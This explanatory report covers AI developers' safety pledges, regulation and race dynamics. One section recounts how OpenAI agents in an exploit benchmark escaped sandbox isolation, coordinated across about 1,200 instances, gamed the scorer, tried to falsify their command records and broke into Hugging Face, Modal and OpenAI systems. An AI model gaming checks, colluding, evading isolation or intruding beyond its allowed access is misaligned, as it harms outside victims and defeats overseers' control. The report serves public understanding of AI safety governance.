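# International agreement among AI developers on shared safety rules, and security as an alternative

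## Who builds frontier AI, and why common rules are being discussed

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains models at or near that level. Few such developers exist, and most are in the United States or China. Each developer decides, within any limits its government sets, how to test a model before release, how to guard it against theft and how soon to start on the next one. During 2026 the heads of the leading US companies and more than a thousand of their employees began to argue publicly that no company can handle some of these decisions alone. As of early December 2026, no treaty limited how any developer trains or releases a model.

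### From chips to a released model

Training sets the very long list of numbers, called weights, that make up a model. In the first stage, pretraining, a program runs through an enormous body of text, has the model predict each next word fragment, and adjusts the weights after every error. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing software, an automatic scorer marks each attempt, and the program adjusts the weights to make whatever earned a high mark more likely. If a trick earns high marks as reliably as doing the task properly, training reinforces the trick, which researchers call reward hacking.

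Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of them Nvidia's, running for weeks or months. Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each fragment of text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Proposals for regulation often refer to training compute because developers know roughly how much they will use before they begin, and because the chips and electricity required are harder to hide than code.

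Training a frontier model is expensive, but the result is a set of files called weights. Anyone who copies them has the model at almost no cost compared with training it, so theft matters a great deal in the rest of this report.

The leading US companies mostly keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access through an interface, so that they can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and cut users off. Anthropic, for instance, suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls (Fortune, 2026). A developer can instead release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and change. Researchers and small firms gain a great deal from such models, but the developer cannot recall them, and a user with modest skill can remove the safeguards with further training.

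Developers can copy part of a stronger model's ability even when its weights are private. They do this through distillation, which involves sending the stronger model a great many questions and training another model on its answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when rivals do it to them. The programmer Simon Willison records that Anthropic called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" while denying that it had ever sought a ban on open weights.

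Most of the recent alarm is about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, with each generation speeding up the next. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reviewed the evidence in 2026 and found it uneven. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days, though Anthropic ran the experiment itself. AI systems clearly do a good deal of AI research now, but it is much less clear that the gains compound or that AI in general is already advancing faster as a result. Anthropic's measurements suggest that its Mythos models started a new and higher trend, while the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up as of August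 2026.

### The developers

Five US companies do most frontier AI development: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Smaller American ventures include Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, both founded by former OpenAI staff.

The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). Their best models trail the leading American ones, though observers disagree about how far. These companies publish the weights of many of their models, as does Mistral, the main European developer, which is based in Paris. Whether Mistral counts as a frontier developer depends on how close to the leading models a developer's own must be.

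Where AI developers are based matters because legal authority depends on location. Five American companies could agree to common rules, or Congress could impose them, but neither step would bind developers in Hangzhou or Beijing.

### What the rules are meant to prevent

The most familiar harm is misuse, in which someone uses a model to attack computer systems or make a biological weapon. IFP points to research in which current models designed working viral genomes and outperformed human virologists at finding faults in laboratory protocols. Neither result shows that an amateur could build a weapon with a model's help. But one careful developer is not enough to prevent misuse, because a person it refuses can go to another company or download an open-weight model without anyone's approval.

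Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people running them, who cannot reliably stop them. Until recently, this was largely confined to theory and laboratory demonstrations. According to IFP, faster automation of research would make the problem worse if models improved more quickly than the monitoring around them.

Competition between developers makes the other harms more likely. Testing models and fixing the problems found takes time, and a company that takes that time may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Competition can also reward safety if customers want it. Anthropic built its strategy on that hope, which Amodei calls a race to the top. In September 2026, in *We Must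 Pace the Frontier*, he concluded that the strategy was not enough on its own and that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities.

IFP adds the risk that power will become concentrated in whichever company automates its own research first, though it describes this risk as speculative.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the model must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof of success. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which act step by step using tools. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI puts on its products, because the aim was to find out what the models could do.

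Two accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models, and two of its staff members wrote its account with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

For 198 of the tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer, and some tasks turned out to be impossible. The sandboxes also had a gap, because agents could reach an internal package store named Artifactory to install software, and a directory that one agent created there was visible to the others. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used this gap to ask for help. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

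According to a summary by Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, the agents needed only about four hours to find a universal cheat by reverse-engineering the formula that generates the flags. This would have been enough to pass. However, the published paper on ExploitGym describes a second check, on whether the flag came from the intended weakness, and the agents treated this check as real in their written reasoning. OpenAI's version did not include it, but hundreds of agents then spent days on ways to deceive it. They tried to replace the target programs and falsify the records of their own commands, and some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest.

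This search led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for much of the industry. Agents went there mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent collected 14 login credentials that were exposed on the internet. On 11 July, agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and they obtained some private data and the credentials for a range of internal systems. Agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

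Hugging Face found the intrusion first. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff linked it to the attack the next day, and the company admitted its part on 21 July. For about a week, OpenAI did not know that its own models were attacking another firm.

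There is reason for some caution about METR's figures. Its investigators spent only six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI decided which dates and questions were in scope and could redact non-public information. There were so many records that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigators took no payment. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, so most of the evidence on that point comes from OpenAI itself.

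That evidence can support the view that this was one company's failure. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board, but the news did not reach the people who later handled the first security problem. The monitors that OpenAI runs on many other workloads were off for this test, and the company says they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. One might conclude that a better-run laboratory would have had no incident and that no common rule would have been necessary.

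The debate went further for good reasons. Other organisations had similar trouble on a smaller scale. Amodei acknowledges incidents at Anthropic, and IFP also names the UK's AI Security Institute. The victims of the OpenAI incident were not part of the test and had no say in how OpenAI ran it. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon, and fixing its own sandboxes will not contain those models.

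A developer that makes repairs also loses time to rivals that don't. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release and held back its largest planned training run, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said soon afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) places this remark alongside the difficulty of any one company slowing down alone. In this debate, pacing means slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

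### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of frontier companies published a short open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It does not mention Hugging Face. The signers argue that AI companies believe they are close to automating AI research, that capability might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down on its own. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

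The list of names grew quickly. A copy from the first evening, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter of them anonymous, and Willison later counted 1,324. Zvi Mowshowitz, who printed the full text on his blog, thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, passes on an early tally by company:

| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
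| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff totals come from LinkedIn and are rough. The signatories' seniority is more informative than the percentages. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously absent.

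That breadth made the letter less precise. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI could well destroy humanity, complained that the wording played down the danger and let readers think ordinary security measures would deal with it. IFP, which approaches the subject quite differently, found "pacing" vague enough to cover many policies. It judged that only the claim about automated research had empirical support and that the claims about risk and remedy relied more on qualitative argument, but it still favoured preparing. Signing committed nobody to anything. The letter is good evidence that senior people at rival companies share a worry, but weak evidence that their employers would give up revenue or position over it, even though by the end of November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for outright limits.

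The signers asked for tools but did not say what anyone could build with them. Can competing developers and their governments agree on safety rules and keep to them? What happens to an agreement if a capable developer stays outside it and can continue at full speed while learning from those who have slowed down? If agreement fails or covers too few developers, can security, meaning the protection of models against theft, copying and abuse, take its place?

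## What counts as an agreement among developers, and how past ones have held

Since 2023, AI developers have made many promises about safety to governments, to the public and occasionally to each other. The press tends to call all of these agreements, though they have little in common. Four questions help distinguish them: who takes on a duty, what the duty is, who checks whether they keep it, and what they lose if they don't.

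The content of the duty matters most. If a company promises to publish a safety plan by a certain date, anyone can check whether it did. If it promises to manage risks responsibly, it can hardly break that promise, because it decides what "responsibly" means. Checking and consequences depend on each other, because a breach has to be discovered before the company can face consequences, and the company has little reason to mind discovery if none follow.

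| Form | Who takes on the duty | What they promise | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | One company | Whatever it has written, until it changes the text | Mainly the company itself | Bad press, unhappy staff |
| Parallel pledges | Several companies, each for itself | Similar things in similar words | Journalists and researchers | Bad press |
| Joint standard | Every company that adopts it | One common text, often with a common test | An auditor or standards body | Loss of certification or membership |
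| Pledge brokered by a government | The companies that sign | Terms settled with officials | Officials, if the terms give them a role | Bad press, official displeasure |
| Law | Every company in the jurisdiction | What the statute requires | Regulators and courts | Fines, court orders, damages |

A joint standard can be enforced even if no law requires it. Visa, Mastercard and other big card companies maintain one set of security rules for shops that take cards, and a shop that ignores them can face penalties under its contract with its bank. Frontier developers have nothing like this yet.

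Any of these forms could also be reciprocal, with each side's duty depending on the other's performance. Most contracts are, so a builder whose client stops paying may stop building. Under a shared safety rule in the full sense, each developer accepts a limit on condition that its rivals accept it too, and it has grounds to object or withdraw if they cheat. Most AI pledges have no such condition. Each company makes its own promise, with no obligation to its competitors.

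### Seoul, May 2024

The most international of the pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came out of a summit in Seoul that the British and South Korean governments organised. Sixteen companies signed the commitments on 21 May 2024. Silicon Republic's *Global AI leaders agree to safety rules at Seoul summit* (2024) lists signatories including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and xAI, as well as Mistral, Samsung and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign.

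Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its most advanced models, when it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and how it will keep risks below that threshold. The companies were to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments, and to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. If no safeguard could keep a risk below the threshold, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

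That last clause is much weaker than an agreement to stop, because each company sets its own threshold and can set it high. Two companies with equally dangerous models could reach opposite conclusions, and both would be keeping their word. The signatories also did not appoint anyone to inspect them.

Publishing a framework was the simplest commitment and the easiest to check. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR found that twelve companies had published one, including ten of the original 16 signatories. The six signatories that had not were IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, Mistral (the main European signatory) and Zhipu (the only Chinese one).

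Even that count is slightly generous. On the day the Paris summit opened, xAI published a draft that applied only to future models it was not yet developing. The company promised a final version within three months but took six.

It is harder to tell whether companies then follow their frameworks. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model at the time, and published safety information about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google answered that it was keeping them. It had called the first release experimental, so part of the dispute was about when a model counts as released. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, and Google faced no penalty other than bad publicity.

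### The Chinese companies' version

The organisers of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu joined, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge called the AI Safety Commitments. By then, 32 companies, including most of the makers of powerful generative models, had joined at least one of the two pledges, counting Zhipu once.

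Singer found identical or nearly identical sentences in the two documents and concluded that the Chinese drafters had worked directly from the Seoul text. He sees this as part of a pattern. China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk from a British summit in November 2023. A domestic version lets officials present an idea as Chinese before they accept the international version.

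| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find dangerous behaviour) | Much the same |
| Openness | Inform others about what models can and cannot do | Much the same |
| Organisation | Internal structures responsible for safety | Much the same |
| Dangerous thresholds | The heart of the document: set limits, and state what the company will do when a model reaches them | No comparable focus |
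| Data and infrastructure security | Less detailed | More comprehensive requirements |
| Open-source projects | Not singled out | A specific line on safety measures |
| Sponsor | British and South Korean governments | An industry alliance under the guidance of a Chinese ministry |

The overlap is encouraging, but it is limited to the least demanding parts. The documents diverge on thresholds, which matter more than the rest of the table for anyone who hopes that developers in both countries might one day slow down together. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive to a government that wanted to show it was embracing AI, some years after a crackdown on its technology companies had done lasting damage.

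On the other hand, a voluntary pledge may carry more weight in China than in the United States. The think tank that announced the commitments belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also guides the industry alliance that led the work. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of that alliance issued recommendations and drew up a "self-discipline" pledge for the industry. Chinese regulators later used that work as a basis for their rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If this pattern holds, the 2024 commitments will also feed into regulation. But Singer was writing only a month after the companies signed, so he could judge what they had promised but not yet how they acted on it.

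### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The Seoul signatories left each company to write its own safety framework, so the agreement depends heavily on whether companies keep their frameworks when doing so hurts their business. Anthropic's case is the most instructive because its framework was the earliest and was long among the strictest.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how much harm they could do and set safeguards for each level. It said it would pause training if its models were about to become too dangerous for its existing safeguards, and resume once the safeguards were adequate. Under the policy, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the stricter protections of level 3, because it could not rule out that the model would help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon. But the company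 never reached the point where the policy would have required it to pause training.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic no longer commits to holding back when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The new version instead adds more reporting, through Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the safeguards Anthropic intends to build, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

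The company's main reason was that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop training. A more technical reason was that the company's tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Another was that some safeguards the old policy implied for later levels, such as protection against the best-equipped state hackers, were probably beyond any single company without government help.

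Critics answered that Anthropic had rivals in 2023 as well, and that the promise was supposed to hold under this kind of pressure. If a promise to pause lapses when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, outsiders can infer very little from it about what the company will do. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, liked the emphasis on reporting but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow in small steps, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic also wrote the rule, decided whether it was meeting it, and then replaced it. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) objects more generally that AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards for judging their own systems.

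Anthropic's argument about rivals supports the new policy better than it defends the old promise. If a pause by one company is useless, it was also useless when Anthropic promised one, and the company received credit for that promise for more than two years. Still, an honest revision is better than a policy that everyone inside the company knows it will ignore.

If a developer can rewrite its own pledge, the pledge binds it only to the extent that rewriting it in public is difficult. Anthropic had to publish its change, explain it and face criticism, and it went ahead anyway. This was still a real constraint, since a company with no written policy could have changed course without anybody noticing. But a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do next year, and it can't learn that from a pledge Anthropic can rewrite. In April 2025, OpenAI had already reserved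 the right in its own framework to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

In Seoul, Anthropic had also agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. It is unclear whether version 3.0 is compatible with that commitment, and the signatories did not appoint anyone to decide.

California has closed part of this gap by law. Since January 2026 the state has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and its attorney general can seek up to a million dollars for a violation. A developer can still make important changes to its framework, including ones that weaken it, if the new version meets the law's basic requirements and the developer publishes it with its reasons within 30 days.

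A company can also be sued without having broken a pledge. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI violated California's computer-fraud law and argue that its agents' acting autonomously is no excuse.

### The White House Accord

The Hugging Face attack and the incidents that other companies disclosed afterwards led the US government to get involved. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump wants his administration to use for AI.

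Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and representatives of Microsoft attended the White House gathering. Neither company signed, although both had signed in Seoul. No Chinese or European developer takes part.

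Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text. The companies commit themselves to four "layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
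- An internal team with the authority to make sure that these controls work and that the company repairs any faults.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and sees to it that the company fixes the problems.

The signatories will also meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They accept that, in time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

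The companies promised more than they had in Seoul by committing to an outside auditor and a board committee, which a company either has or doesn't have. But they also promised less, because none of the accord's four layers includes a level of risk at which a company must stop or even delay. The day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which the accord would not have required it to do.

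The accord does not provide for a common auditor appointed by the government or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company therefore picks its own auditor, and the auditors may test different things. Companies choose their own auditors in finance too, but there the law prescribes how they keep their accounts and can punish an auditor who signs off on false ones. AI auditors have no equivalent rules.

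The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. Asked whether it was binding, Trump said he thought it was "morally binding". The companies also have no obligations to one another. They declared that each is responsible for its own technology, and that they consider the controls necessary whether or not anyone requires them. No company can therefore cite a rival's failure as grounds for complaint or as a reason to stop complying. Under the categories in the table of forms, the accord is a set of parallel pledges hosted by a government, plus a plan to work towards a joint standard.

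*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports mixed views of the accord. Zuckerberg called it "a start". Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. Robin Jia, another engineer there, doubted that anyone should put so much faith in self-policing when the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as the models advance. The article also notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised them before.

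The layer that gives power to an internal team deserves some scepticism because of what happened at OpenAI. *The New York Times*, which had seen company emails, reported that staff raised concerns about the security of OpenAI's models months before the Hugging Face attack, and that the company ignored them. According to Duball's summary, executives had called for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI already had people who saw the problem, so another team will help only if executives have to listen to it.

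On 3 December the White House met the six signatories and issued a statement setting deadlines for some of these commitments (quoted in CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) reports that they must also draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December.

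These dates are the most useful addition to the accord so far, since the original text had no dates. If the companies disclose what they have done, anyone can check in January which of them have an auditor. The News International describes the deadlines as firm, which seems fair for the auditor and the internal team. But the White House said only that the companies "will aim" to have the independent board committee, which is supposed to review compliance with the whole accord, meet by 31 January. The minimum standards are also internal, so each company may end up with its own minimum.

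The officials who met the companies belong to a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and are not regulators. The task force is assigned to keep America ahead of the world in super intelligence, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026). Trump said on the day of the signing that he would never stifle the technology. A government with that priority may sincerely want its companies to be safe, but it has little reason to punish a late one as a warning to others.

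The administration has a second voluntary arrangement with developers, and its terms are secret. It supports an executive order of 2 June 2026 and provides for federal review of frontier systems. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies asked Trump to publish the arrangement (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials who get early access to a model can probably check far more than any journalist can. However, rivals and foreign governments cannot rely on the developers' promises, because they aren't allowed to read them.

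### What voluntary pledges have changed

The clearest gain is in written safety policies. Before September 2023, no frontier developer had published a document stating which dangers would make it change its plans. Eighteen months later, METR counted twelve such documents. They differ in strictness, but developers now share terms such as "thresholds", "red-teaming" and "safety frameworks", and some of these terms are now used in Chinese too. People who want to negotiate a firmer agreement no longer have to start by defining their terms.

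Lawmakers and regulators have also built on pledges. California's law makes the practice of publishing a framework mandatory, and Chinese regulators have used industry pledges in a similar way. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* counts the developers' voluntary commitments to the White House among the building blocks of a future national system. But Congress is at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson says technology has made the ideas in its earlier AI report obsolete. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments could stand in for law indefinitely and leave the country with "no enforceable accountability".

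There is less evidence about what companies have actually done, and it is less flattering. The best evidence concerns an older set of promises, which companies made to the Biden White House from July 2023 onwards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average was only 17% for the promise to protect model weights from theft, on which eleven companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to disclose their defences, so their security may be better than these scores suggest, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is.

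No pledge so far has set a common threshold for developers or given an independent judge the power to rule that one of them has crossed it. The pledges also haven't made one developer's restraint depend on another's, although Anthropic gave its rivals' behaviour as its main reason for no longer promising to pause.

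## Why developers ask for rules that also bind their rivals

Game theory offers a way to check Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally. The analyst lists what each developer gets from every combination of choices, then works out what each would choose in its own interest.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, have models of similar strength. Each can be cautious, taking the time to test and repair its models, or it can race. The scores below are invented. A's comes first in each pair, and a higher score is better.

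| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B is cautious, developer A gets 3 points by being cautious too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by being cautious and 2 by racing. A therefore gets one more point by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by being cautious. Trust doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will be cautious.

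A penalty can remove the incentive to race. Suppose both developers agree to be cautious, and a developer that races anyway faces a penalty F if inspectors catch it, which happens with probability q. Racing gains the developer 1 but loses it qF on average, so racing is no longer worthwhile once qF exceeds 1. If inspectors always catch a racer, any penalty above 1 is enough. If they catch one racer in four, the penalty has to exceed 4, the entire payoff from racing alone. Under the pledges companies have made so far, both q and F are very low.

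The stag hunt is a different game, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Lowering the lone racer's score in the table from 4 to 2 turns the game into a stag hunt. A now does best by copying B. If B is cautious, A scores 3 for caution and 2 for racing, and if B races, A scores 1 for caution and 2 for racing. Neither side needs the threat of a penalty to be cautious, but each needs confidence that the other will be cautious too. With these scores, A should be cautious if it thinks B is more likely than not to be cautious.

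If an accident would harm everyone, which game fits depends on how the risks add up. Suppose, in the first table, that one racer is enough to cause the danger, that a second adds nothing to it, and that it lowers each developer's payoff by d points on average. A lone racer now gets 4 − d, which is worse than 3 if d is greater than 1. But if B is racing anyway, A suffers the loss either way. It gets 2 − d by racing and 1 − d by holding back, so it races too. A large shared danger of this kind turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which both developers may still race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds something similar in a more elaborate model, where the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison between moving now and waiting because it harms every competitor equally.

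Now suppose that each racer adds a separate risk, which takes h points from everybody. Racing still gains A one point, but A also loses h points from the risk it adds, whatever B does. If h is greater than 1, caution is always the better choice and there is no dilemma. If h is less than 1, the prisoner's dilemma remains. Developers that disagree about the size of the danger therefore see different payoffs, and a company that thinks an accident is unlikely has a reason to race against one that fears it.

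Researchers also disagree about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the prisoner's dilemma describes how advocates of racing see the world, but argues that they may overestimate the prize and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites other researchers who consider the race between states a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt.

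The danger can also build up slowly. In the game used for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the unsafe option earns a player more in every round. Over the whole game, two players who always choose it would earn 68 each if nothing went wrong, compared with 59 each for two who always play safe. But an unsafe player also accumulates a risk of losing everything, and once that risk passes about 13%, both players would have done better by playing safe throughout.

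### Racing to the precipice

There are more than two real AI developers, and each can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a model with both features.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so adding safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capability decides the race when μ is large,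 but a team can win by reducing safety when μ is small.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = ½, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless.

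The result is simplest when every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team always wins, and the only capability gap that matters is its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to cut its own safety to Δ below the leader's, which is worth the risk only if the leader's safety is above Δ/e, where e is the level of enmity between the teams. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e. With full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

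The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Nobody has measured μ or e for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts, and the useful results are the directions of the effects. Less enmity always makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, although it can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. The race is safest when teams don't know even their own capability, which surprised the authors. Real developers know a good deal about their own models, so the practical question is whether they should also know about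 each other's. That depends on enmity. In the table, openness makes a moderately hostile race safer, but it doesn't help in a bitter one, and at higher values of μ it does some harm.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, accept that competition can push companies to neglect safety, but dispute how strongly it forces them to. They point out that coming first may not be worth so much, because a follower can use the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the regulations are clear. The race may also have no end, in which case a company with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

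Companies also have ordinary reasons to be careful, including pressure from customers, lawsuits and regulators. Askell and her co-authors think these pressures work less well in AI than in most industries. Buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Hugging Face was harmed in this way when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

The paper's main contribution is a list of five conditions that make cooperation easier, each tied to something in the payoff table. High trust raises the probability that a developer assigns to its rival's caution. A larger shared upside raises the 3s that developers get when both are cautious, and a larger shared downside reduces the 2s they get when both race. Lower exposure raises the 1 that a cautious developer gets when its rival races, and a lower advantage from cheating reduces the 4. If the 4 falls below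 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If the 1 also rises above 2, caution is the best choice whatever the rival does. Selfish developers can therefore cooperate if somebody changes the payoffs. The paper suggests joint research, more outside oversight, rewards for meeting safety standards and correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

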